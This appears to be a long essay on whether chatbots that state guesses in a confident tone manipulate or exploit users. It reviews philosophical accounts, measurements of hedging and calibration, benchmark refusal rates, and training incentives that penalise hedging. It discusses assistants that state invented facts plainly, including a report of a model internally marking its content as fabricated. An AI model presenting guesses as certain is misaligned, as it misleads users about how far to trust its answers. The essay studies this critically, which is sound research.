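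Suppose that people speak without hedging 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. Hearing someone speak without hedging should then triple a listener's odds that the speaker is right, since 90/30 = 3. A chatbot that never hedges sounds the same whether it is right or wrong, so its tone should not affect how much anyone believes it.

Now suppose that this chatbot gets 70% of its answers right, and that a user knows this but interprets its tone as she would a person's. She starts with odds of 7 to 3 that an answer is right, triples them to 7 to 1 because of the tone, and ends up 87.5% sure. The chatbot's record justifies only 70% confidence. The other 17.5 percentage points come from a habit she formed by listening to people, and if anything here is exploitation, it is this unjustified excess.

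The claim that chatbots produce the tone whether or not they have grounds is too strong, because they sometimes hedge or decline to answer. If a model speaks plainly in 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the fraction is about 1.19, a plain answer justifies about 73% confidence, and the excess shrinks to 14 points. The argument still holds, but the size of the problem depends on how closely real models' wording follows their accuracy, which has to be measured.

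"Grounds" is also ambiguous. A model that has processed many texts naming Nouakchott as the capital has something like grounds for saying so, even if it shows the user none. The clearest cases are those in which the model couldn't have any grounds. DeVilling reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo. The model had no access to real-time data but answered 3:47 PM, then withdrew the answer when the user asked if it was sure. A single transcript shows that this can happen, but not how often.

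The claim that hearers reasonably act on the signal combines two claims: that they act on it, and that doing so is reasonable. Some users do take a chatbot's word without evidence. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed people scenarios containing dark patterns, and a few participants failed to challenge them because they trusted the system or doubted themselves. One, who gave their own knowledge of AI the lowest of five ratings, saw a flattering reply and said they would "immediately assume that the AI is right". Another, with a rating of two, regarded a possibly biased suggestion as objective fact. But these participants were reacting to flattery and suggestions, and the study did not vary the tone, so their remarks don't show that tone produced their trust.

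It is harder to say whether such trust is reasonable. It is reasonable between people, but less so for a user who has learned that chatbots sound sure of everything. The critic could drop the requirement that the trust be reasonable, since con artists exploit gullible people as well as careful ones. But then she could no longer claim that the user did nothing wrong, and a company could reply that users should know better by now.

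### Objections and replies

A defender of chatbots may object that testimony is itself a reason for belief, so trusting it doesn't bypass reason. Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason it is, but a man who believes it's noon because a woman with a watch told him so is hardly irrational. The objection succeeds against the fourth step's contrast between signals and reasons, because a signal from someone who hedges when unsure is a reason.

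The critic can restate the step to say that the user bases her belief on a confident tone, which would be a reason to believe a person but isn't one here, because the chatbot's tone doesn't vary with its grounds. This version doesn't assume that trusting people is irrational, and it fits Klenk's carelessness view better than Sunstein's view, since Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method, not at whether the target was using her reason.

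A defender can point to the chatbot's record, but this works only when the chatbot is reliable on the kind of question the user is asking. If it is usually right, a plain statement from it is fair evidence, whatever its tone adds. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the user in the example above would go from 95% to about 98% confidence, and the extra three points are hardly worth complaining about. On a subject where it is right only 60% of the time, she would go from 60% to 82%, and she could not tell from the answer that the chatbot was less reliable there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), on how regulators should respond to AI errors, adds that high accuracy can itself be a hazard, since persuasive answers from a system with a good record encourage users to accept information without questioning it. A user who has met no errors in months is probably right to trust most answers, but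 has had little chance to learn which questions the chatbot gets wrong.

Another objection is that an error isn't exploitation, since honest experts make mistakes and nobody calls them manipulative. That is true of some chatbot errors, such as confidently naming a former capital because the training data is out of date. But the argument concerns a policy of sounding sure, which can be at fault even when the answer is true. ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa about three centuries too late. If this was exploitation, it was because the model would have used the same tone whether it had good grounds for the date or had picked it almost at random.

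The defender can object that exploiting people usually means taking advantage of them, and a wrong date in art history seems to benefit nobody. The critic might answer that companies benefit when users find answers satisfying and come back, but this is a claim about business that the premises don't cover. Klenk's account supports calling the answer manipulative, but the critic needs a further argument to call it exploitative.

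Many users ask for short answers. Someone who types "capital of Mauritania" probably wants one word, and an assistant that added an essay on its evidence would annoy her. Brevity is a good defence of leaving out reasons but not of leaving out doubt, because "probably Nouakchott" is only one word longer than "Nouakchott". A user who asks for short answers hasn't agreed to be told guesses as facts. Even if she had, her consent might not make manipulation permissible. Klenk leaves that question open, and mentions users who might willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics because the tactics work.

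Klenk himself raises the objection that worries me most on his behalf: his account may be too broad.

In the 2021 version he accepts that many ordinary sales would count as manipulative, but replies that this is harmless as long as "manipulative" doesn't mean "wrong". By 2024 he is more concerned, and warns that if all generative AI counted as manipulative, the label would make it harder to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses. In the earlier paper he also suggests that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons, since most of them don't grasp causes, let alone reasons. If that inability alone made an answer manipulative, hedging would make no difference, because "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" would come from the same machine. The exploitation argument therefore has to be about why developers and training produced one tone instead of another.

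Klenk proposes a test that compares a system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A difference between them suggests indifference. When a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99, the two outputs might be nearly the same, perhaps with a link added. When the probability is 0.5, a system that aimed to reveal reasons would presumably mention the doubt or the rival answer. So some of a chatbot's plain statements can fail the test while others pass. The test's weakness is that a model that can't put its own uncertainty into words would fail even if its developers cared a great deal about users' reasons.

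### An encyclopedia, a bluffing expert and an adviser without sources

Uniform confidence isn't enough to make an answer manipulative. An encyclopedia states almost everything in the same flat tone, and a short entry may give no sources, but that doesn't make it manipulative. Editors are supposed to drop or qualify claims they can't support, so a claim's inclusion is evidence for it, even though its tone isn't. A chatbot, however, usually tries to answer whatever the user asks. If it declined every question on which it was close to guessing, its plain statements would be about as good evidence as an encyclopedia's.

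Suppose a patient asks a doctor a question outside her field, and she answers with complete confidence because she doesn't want to look ignorant. He trusts her because doctors usually say when they don't know, and she uses that trust to hide that she is guessing. This is manipulation on nearly any account, even if her answer is right. DeVilling gives a similar case, in which a doctor who is 60% confident of a diagnosis tells the patient that he definitely has the disease.

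The third case is an adviser who never explains herself but always says how sure she is, and whose 60% claims come true six times in ten. Her answers are as unsupported as the chatbot's, and her clients have only her word to go on, but they believe her to the right degree. It would be odd to call this exploitation, although a client who wanted to learn the subject could reasonably complain. On the carelessness view she is probably innocent too, if her wording lets clients tell how strong her reasons are.

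Applying each account to these cases, and to a chatbot that states a guess plainly, gives the following verdicts on whether the source manipulates:

| Account | Encyclopedia | Bluffing doctor | Adviser without sources | Guessing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No | Yes, until the user learns how it works |
| Bypassing reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intention to trick | No | Yes | No | No |
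| Carelessness | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if its tone serves to win belief regardless of reasons |

On the bypassing account, everyone manipulates, which is Klenk's objection to it. The other three accounts differ only on the chatbot. The adviser's case shows that a missing source does not make an answer manipulative. Whether an answer manipulates depends on whether its wording responds to doubt and, on the carelessness view, also on the reason if it doesn't.

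### The polite liar

The doctor bluffs because she wants to look competent, but a language model has no reputation to protect, so the critic has to explain what takes the place of her motive. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative only if it has a goal, and in 2024 he wrote that applications such as ChatGPT could not yet pursue goals other than predicting text. If so, they do not manipulate anyone on his account, however indifferent they are.

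DeVilling's November 2025 preprint offers a possible goal. Developers commonly have people choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to score well with the reward model. DeVilling argues that the people choosing tend to prefer fluent, complete and confident answers to hedged ones, so training rewards sounding confident whether or not the answer is justified. In DeVilling's account, the result is a "polite liar", an assistant that invents an answer when it has none because people like getting answers and it was trained on their preferences.

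DeVilling uses "liar" figuratively and takes the diagnosis from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. In DeVilling's summary, a liar must track the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth and cares only about the impression he makes. DeVilling turns this into a criterion that doesn't require the speaker to have a mind. An assertion is bullshit when its expected effect on the audience, rather than the evidence, determines how strongly it comes across. Klenk had earlier described manipulation as closer to bullshit than to lying and suggested that generative AI systems are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense.

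DeVilling acknowledges that the argument is purely conceptual, and it overstates its case in claiming that the preferences used in training don't encode truth at all. People do mark down errors they notice, and Klenk's article cites work by Ouyang and colleagues, who found that preference training made a model's answers more truthful than those of GPT-3, which had no such training. Training is therefore at most partly indifferent to truth. It rewards truth where the people comparing answers can recognise it, and rewards a confident tone even where they can't. This narrower claim is enough for the exploitation argument, because users are also most exposed on questions they can't check.

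Preference training aims at answers that people choose, while Klenk's first condition requires an aim to make someone do, think or feel something. People can prefer an answer without believing it, as when someone likes a crisp answer for its style but still checks it. The critic can reply that people like confident answers largely because they make the question seem settled, in which case the tone works by producing belief. Which view is right depends on why people choose as they do, and philosophical argument can't decide that.

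DeVilling also proposes a quantity for training to keep in proportion, the confidence-evidence ratio:

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

The numerator is how forcefully the answer asserts its claim, judged by its hedges and qualifiers, and the denominator is how well the claim is grounded. A value near 1 means that the two match, and a much larger value means that the answer sounds more certain than the evidence justifies. DeVilling calls the ratio a guiding principle and admits that nobody yet knows how to measure the denominator well. The suggested measures, such as overlap with authoritative documents, depend on whether supporting evidence exists, not on whether the user sees it. "It's Nouakchott" would therefore score close to 1 even without a source, which matches the verdict on the adviser.

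### Four signs of unearned trust

Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. Whether a chatbot's tone is manipulative depends on how it came about, and in his 2022 chapter he argues that a person has been manipulated only if an injustice explains her behaviour. Observing users can't establish that a tone is manipulative or that someone has been manipulated. Asking them won't help much, since people have, as Klenk notes, a questionable record of spotting manipulation. Observation can show whether users trust an answer more than the assistant warrants, and there are four signs to look for.

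A confident tone may increase belief even when the evidence stays the same. An experimenter can test this by giving two groups the same answer with the same evidence, or none, and adding "I'm sure" for one group only. If that group believes the answer more, the added words made the difference. The group's reaction could be sensible, since confident people are right more often than hesitant ones and the participants had little else to go on. But this defends the assistant only if its own confident answers are also right more often, so an experimenter needs to know the assistant's accuracy at each level of confidence as well as the users' reactions.

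Users may also believe longer answers more when they are no more accurate. This is harder to call manipulation, because a longer answer often contains reasons, and a user convinced by a bad argument has still been influenced by reasons. Among people, the ability to talk at length about a subject is also some evidence of knowing it. To separate trust in the speaker from persuasion by argument, an experimenter would have to lengthen the answer with material that gives no support, such as a restatement of the question, and see whether belief still rises.

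Users may rely on plain answers as much as on answers that claim certainty, as Zhou and colleagues' participants roughly did. The defender can say that these participants understood the convention correctly, because a person who says "It's noon" is claiming to know the time, and adding "I'm certain" would sound strange. But by that convention, an assistant that states its guesses plainly is claiming to know them. A better reply is that people can rely on an answer without trusting it. Someone filling in a crossword may accept either kind of answer because a mistake does no harm, and if people accept nearly everything, they will rely on both kinds about equally whatever they believe. Equal reliance is stronger evidence of equal trust when participants lose something by accepting wrong answers and have a real alternative to relying on the assistant.

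Finally, users may keep trusting an assistant that is often wrong. The defender can answer that most of them never find out about its errors. Someone who asks for the date of a painting and moves on gets no feedback, and she would go on trusting a faulty gauge for the same reason. Checking may also be more trouble to her than the occasional mistake. Neither answer applies if an experimenter tells participants after each question whether the assistant was right. On every theory of testimony, a speaker's known record of errors is a reason to believe her less. If participants still rely heavily on the assistant when they know about its errors and mistakes have serious consequences, the defender needs another explanation, such as that they know too little about the subject to do better without it.

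## Measurements of models: how certain they are and how certain they sound

The exploitation argument works only to the extent that how confident a chatbot sounds doesn't match the strength of its grounds. Testing this requires measuring, for every answer, how sure the model was and how sure the answer sounds. Neither is simple to measure, because estimates of a model's confidence vary with the method used, and people disagree about how much doubt a phrase such as "I believe" expresses.

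### Reading a model's confidence

One method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the words or pieces of words it builds answers from. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. If the model produced "Nouakchott" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, the product would be about 0.75. Long answers have smaller products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use perplexity, which averages over length.

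These probabilities belong to a string of words, though, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. A model that is certain of the city but might write "Nouakchott", "It's Nouakchott" or "The capital is Nouakchott" splits its probability among the three and looks unsure. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, describe this as a known fault of the approach. A practical obstacle is that companies selling access to their models usually also withhold the token probabilities (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*).

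A researcher can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model gives to the word "true". This avoids the problem of phrasing, because every version of the answer leads to the same yes-or-no question. The method still requires access to token probabilities.

Agreement across repeated samples requires nothing but text. Yona, Aharoni and Geva, in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, took a model's answer $A$ to a question and then had the model answer the same question $k = 20$ more times. A second language model, acting as judge, decided which of the new answers $A_i$ contradicted the first:

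$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[A \text{ contradicts } A_i\bigr]$$

If the model first says that Barack Obama was born in 1961, then "August 4, 1961" counts as agreement and "1962" as a contradiction. Five contradictions in twenty answers would give a confidence of 0.75. The judge's scores correlated at 0.97 with the researchers' own labels on 100 examples, so the counting is reliable. However, it measures only consistency, and a model that has learned the wrong capital for a country may repeat it in all twenty answers.

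The easiest way to measure a model's certainty is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer. The model generates that percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, so it may not reflect the token probabilities or the agreement between samples.

Tao and colleagues compared these methods on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, using SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Asking the model whether its answer was true did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.49. Perplexity reached 0.71, stated percentages 0.73, and a measure of agreement between samples 0.78. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, perplexity did best, at 0.81. A claim that a model "knew" it was guessing therefore depends on the method used, and is safer when several methods agree.

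### Scoring the wording

Zhou and colleagues sorted models' answers by the phrases in them that express certainty or doubt. They read the answers, wrote search patterns for each phrase, and checked 100 matches by hand. They went through this process six times, until the patterns were more than 90% accurate, and ended up with 76 phrases for certainty (strengtheners) and 105 for doubt (hedges). This method shows whether an answer contains a strengthener or hedge, but it puts "I'm not certain" and "I have no idea" in the same category.

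Yona and colleagues measured an answer's decisiveness on a scale, defining it as the probability that a reader would give to the answer's claim, judging by the answer alone. They had a language model estimate this probability, and for phrases such as "highly likely", its estimates roughly matched what people had said in a survey. Duan and colleagues compiled a table of 115 phrases from the psychological literature, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. The scores range from 0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "tossup" to 0.99 for "definite".

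Tao and colleagues had 10,000 phrasings each rated by five people, from 0 to 100, for how certain they sounded, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error on new phrasings was about 7 points, compared with about 17 when GPT-5 did the scoring by Yona and colleagues' method. Some of that precision comes from discarding ratings that fell too far from the average of the most careful raters, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings must have been honest disagreement. Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. Any single figure for how certain an answer sounds is an average over readers who may interpret it quite differently.

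### The models of 2023 and 2024

Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models 284 multiple-choice questions. The models were GPT-4 and two earlier OpenAI models, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each question was asked with 49 instructions, for a total of 125,244 queries. Under the standard instruction, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. Instructions to reason step by step raised the share to 16%, and instructions that asked for expressions of certainty raised it to 65%.

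The 5% figure is partly due to the format. A multiple-choice question that ends in "Answer:" invites a single letter, and a student taking an exam wouldn't write "perhaps B" either. The answers the models gave when asked to show how sure they were are more informative. On average, 20% of these answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges, and six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. The smallest LLaMA-2 and the lightweight Claude Instant used more hedges than strengtheners.

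Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, while guessing would score 25%. The markers carried information, since the odds of being right were about 2.4 times as high after a strengthener as after a hedge. But a reader who took "I'm certain" at face value would have been wrong nearly half the time. Developers have long since replaced all nine models, and these numbers are now mainly a baseline.

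Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini in 2024, and compared the wording with the model's own confidence. For an answer that makes a single claim, their score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \bigl|\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}\bigr|$$

They then averaged it so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its confidence averages 0.5. Without special instructions, none of the five models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Many of their answers warranted hedges, since even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 confidence on PopQA.

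With instructions to hedge when uncertain, the best result was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and GPT-4 reached 0.63. The improvement is smaller than these scores suggest. By the same formula, a model that worded every answer as if it had a 50% chance of being right would score 0.75, because 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. A middling score therefore doesn't show that the hedges were on the uncertain answers, and Yona and colleagues' plots suggest that they mostly weren't. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that changed between samples.

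### Do newer models do better?

By default, how certain a chatbot sounds hardly indicates whether its answer is correct. Tao and colleagues scored the ordinary wording of GPT-5's answers to SimpleQA questions and got an AUC of 0.50, the same as for the user in the earlier worked example who heard every answer in the same tone. The AUC for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.62.

When Tao and colleagues told the models to hedge if uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 improved much more than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4's AUC rose to 0.82 and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while GPT-5's AUC rose only to 0.53 and its calibration error stayed at 0.47. Refusals probably explain some of Claude's improvement, since the AUC counts a refusal as an answer with zero confidence. The order reversed when the researchers asked for percentages. GPT-5's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUC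 0.72), but Claude Sonnet 4's did no better than chance (0.49).

The Claude result bears on Klenk's test for indifference, which is unfair to a model that can't put its uncertainty into words. Claude Sonnet 4 could, but did so only when asked, and ordinary users don't open a conversation with instructions about hedging. Training can change this default. Tao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on sentences whose hedging matched how much its own repeated answers varied. With no instruction to hedge, its AUC then rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

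All these scores assume that a model uses "perhaps" to mean what people mean by it, but it might not. A model could say "perhaps" whenever its confidence was 0.9, and a user who had learned this could read it correctly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such consistent meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, gave them questions from 11 datasets, and estimated the average confidence behind each phrase from the agreement between sampled answers. They counted a statement with no marker as a phrase of its own.

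Liu and Cohan found that a model's phrases were at best a rough guide to its confidence. Within one dataset, a model's average confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence in a new sentence containing that phrase with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied the averages to a different dataset, GPT-5's error grew from 0.11 to 0.26. So a user who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" about history would have to learn this again for medicine. The averages for different phrases were also close together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, their standard deviation was only 8% of their mean, so if the mean were 0.8, a typical phrase's average would be about 0.06 away from it.

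Most models did rank their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out plain statements, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, and for the larger Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27. So any hedge is worth noticing, but it would be a mistake to read much into whether the model wrote "possibly" or "probably".

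Duan and colleagues compared phrases with accuracy instead. They had models answer with phrases of uncertainty, noted which answers were right, and searched for the value of each phrase that best predicted this. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the results differed widely from human usage:

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy | What people mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
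| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Someone who took GPT-4o's "very likely" as people normally mean it would be about fifty points too confident, while answers with "I think" were right slightly more often than the phrase suggests. I wouldn't rely on the individual numbers, because the fit used only about 300 questions, GPT-4o is an old model, and a value of exactly zero for "likely" suggests a handful of unlucky examples. The broader result is more reliable. The probabilities people normally attach to these phrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance, at 0.41.

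### Errors and refusals in 2026

A model that isn't sure can also decline to answer, and scores on a benchmark that allows for this have risen sharply. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs and which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged, so a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others were above zero. After its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 44.

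Artificial Analysis publishes each leading model's accuracy or its rate of wrong answers alongside the net score, and the remaining figures can be calculated from these. The first three rows below come from rankings it published earlier in 2026, with GPT-5.5 from a later edition. The last two come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the rest.

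| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share right, of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro knew about the same amount, but the newer model gave little more than half as many wrong answers because it declined to answer far more often. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ in the same way. When Fable 5.1 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three, compared with about one time in nine for Carbon.

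Developers' own tests tell a similarly mixed story. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reports that the model's accuracy on the public part of the same benchmark was 11% higher than its predecessor's, but that its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher. The summary mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, without saying how many. (A test that the company calls "Overconfidence", on which Opus 5 did almost perfectly, is about something else: whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command.)

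Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions in English. When the model produced invented facts, the descriptions often presented the content as fabricated. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a model states as fact what it represents internally as made up. The finding calls for caution because the researchers examined mostly conversations that their monitoring had already flagged as worrying, they used an early version of the model that Anthropic never released, and the descriptions are themselves the output of a trained model.

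Current models don't always guess when a question is hard, either. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of another Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of a set of deliberately difficult questions in 12 languages and gave wrong answers to 12.1%.

### What accuracy does to the charge

Declining to answer helps the defender of chatbots more than accuracy does. A user who reads every plain answer as 95% certain would be 19 points too confident in Fable 5.1 on these questions and only 2 points too confident in Gemini 4 Carbon, although Fable answers more of them correctly. Carbon's refusals come close to the encyclopedia's practice of leaving out what it can't support.

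The 95% is only an assumption, and measurements of models can't replace it, because they record what a model wrote, not how much a user believed it. Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments with users, but those recorded whether people relied on an answer, not how likely they thought it was to be right. Tao and colleagues' raters assigned numbers to phrases, but they weren't trying to answer a question of their own and had nothing at stake. A GPT-5 user who had learned to trust every answer only as much as the model's average accuracy warrants wouldn't be overconfident, however uniform the model's tone. A score also can't show whether someone who believed a wrong answer did so because of its tone, its content, or the lack of another source.

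The benchmark's rates also don't show how often models err in everyday chat, because its questions are hard and the models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. The benchmark doesn't mark hedged wrong answers separately, so some of the errors in the table may have been hedged.

Higher accuracy does little to help the user find the errors that remain. If the tone of an answer doesn't indicate whether it is right and she checks answers at random, she will find a mistake in about one in four answers from Fable 5.1 and one in fourteen from Carbon. The more accurate the model, the less often a check finds an error, and the more sensible it becomes to stop checking. Better models don't seem to make up for this by choosing their words more carefully. Across Liu and Cohan's 13 models, the phrases used by the more accurate ones tended to be closer together in confidence (a correlation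 of −0.61), though this may be partly because a model that is usually sure has less doubt to express.

Refusing to answer also has a downside. Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer and got 59% right, compared with 68% for Fable 5.1. Someone who plans to look everything up anyway is better off with the model that guesses, since even a wrong guess gives her something to check.

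## Studies of training: why assistants seldom hedge

Claude Sonnet 4 expressed its doubts well when researchers told it to, but rarely did so otherwise. Its training had evidently left it able to hedge without making this a habit.

Assistants get most of their manner from the training that follows pretraining. A company starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tunes it on example answers. In preference training, a reward model then learns to score the answers people picked above the ones they rejected, and the assistant learns to write answers that score higher. If the picked answers contain fewer hedges than the rejected ones, the reward model can learn to score "I'm not sure" lower, and the assistant then writes it less often, even if nobody wrote a rule about hedging.

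### Where the confident wording comes in

Zhou and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which confident wording appears. Using the same instructions as in their audit of default answers, they compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family (a base model, one fine-tuned on examples, and one trained on preferences) with one another, and Meta's LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions. The base and fine-tuned models wrote more hedges than strengtheners. The preference-trained models generally wrote more strengtheners, although the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model still wrote more hedges. Raising the temperature to its maximum, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not bring the hedges back. The companies may have changed other things between versions, so the comparison shows roughly when the wording changed but can't isolate the cause.

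For more direct evidence, they tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities with answers in 30 common phrasings, and compared its average scores with how often people in their experiment had relied on each kind of wording.

| Wording | Average reward score | Relied on by people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
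| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

People relied on strengtheners and plain statements about equally, but the reward model scored plain statements much higher. Adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer lowered its score by 3.2 points, more than the 2.7-point difference between a strengthener and a hedge. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to state everything plainly, without strengtheners or hedges.

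The reward model had been trained on four public sets of comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues counted the hedges and strengtheners in those too. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters preferred plain texts to texts with either kind of marker, and they liked hedged texts least. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

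The raters' dislike was mild. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these percentages imply that texts with a hedge were rejected about 53% of the time, and texts with a strengthener about 52%. The reward model's scores look much more lopsided, perhaps because "I'm not sure, maybe it's" makes up most of a one-line answer about a capital, whereas a hedge in a long summary is easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues describe all the choices as human, although one of the four datasets is called "synthetic".

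Other preference data, however, may favour emphatic certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models put uncertainty into words, cites research that found a bias towards highly certain responses both in a reward model and in an assistant trained directly on preferences.

### Were the hedged answers simply worse?

Raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were less accurate. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, answers with hedges were right much less often than answers with strengtheners. A rater who cared only about accuracy would then reject more hedged answers than plain ones. Counting markers in chosen and rejected texts can't rule this out, because the two texts in a pair differ in much more than their hedges.

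Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed the difference in quality by changing only the wording. They tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the one then leading a public ranking. Each model scored answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, with each answer worded both as "The answer is..." and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

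All five models got the bottom of this order wrong, significantly preferring wrong answers stated flatly to the same answers with a hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

Quality can't explain these scores, since both versions give the same answer and the hedged version of a wrong answer at least warns the reader. But the result concerns reward models and doesn't show what motivated the raters. If hedged answers in the raters' comparisons were usually worse, a reward model that can't check the facts might treat a hedge as a sign of error, as a listener does with a hesitant speaker. In that case, the raters would have judged fairly, and the reward model would have applied a real pattern to cases where it does harm. Testing this would require showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge, on questions they couldn't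 check.

The assistant loses points for admitting a well-founded doubt, whatever the rater's reason for choosing another answer. On the view that manipulation is a form of carelessness, this penalty matters more than the rater's reason.

Developers can remove a bias of this sort once they look for it. The oldest of the five models favoured long-winded answers, and the makers of newer ones curated their data so thoroughly to prevent this that several now penalise long answers too much. All five models still penalise hedging, however.

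Some training methods penalize hedging deliberately, for understandable reasons. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images. Because a model could fool the automatic judge by writing "possibly" and "appears" throughout, the method allows a quota of hedges that grows with the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each hedge over the quota. Five hedges over the quota cut the reward by almost 40%. The rule discourages evasion, but it counts hedges without checking whether the model was unsure, so it would also penalize an honest caption of a blurred photograph with many doubtful details.

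### Why tests reward a guess

Raters' preferences explain why assistants leave "probably" out of a guess, but they don't fully explain why assistants guess when they could say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Some wrong guesses start in pretraining. Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that hasn't seen a birthday often enough can only produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely invent capital cities, which appear many times in the text. Later training could teach the model to decline questions it can't answer,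 but most tests don't reward it for doing so.

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, and even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine were graded this way. The tenth had a language model apply a rubric that allowed partial credit, but even there "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

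Suppose the test also subtracts $L$ points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then scores on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

and guessing beats abstaining only if $p > L/(1+L)$. For the 20% guess, the break-even penalty is a quarter of a point, since 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. Anything larger makes "I don't know" the better answer. The same formula gives the penalty that suits any chosen threshold.

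| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if more than | Average score, 20% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
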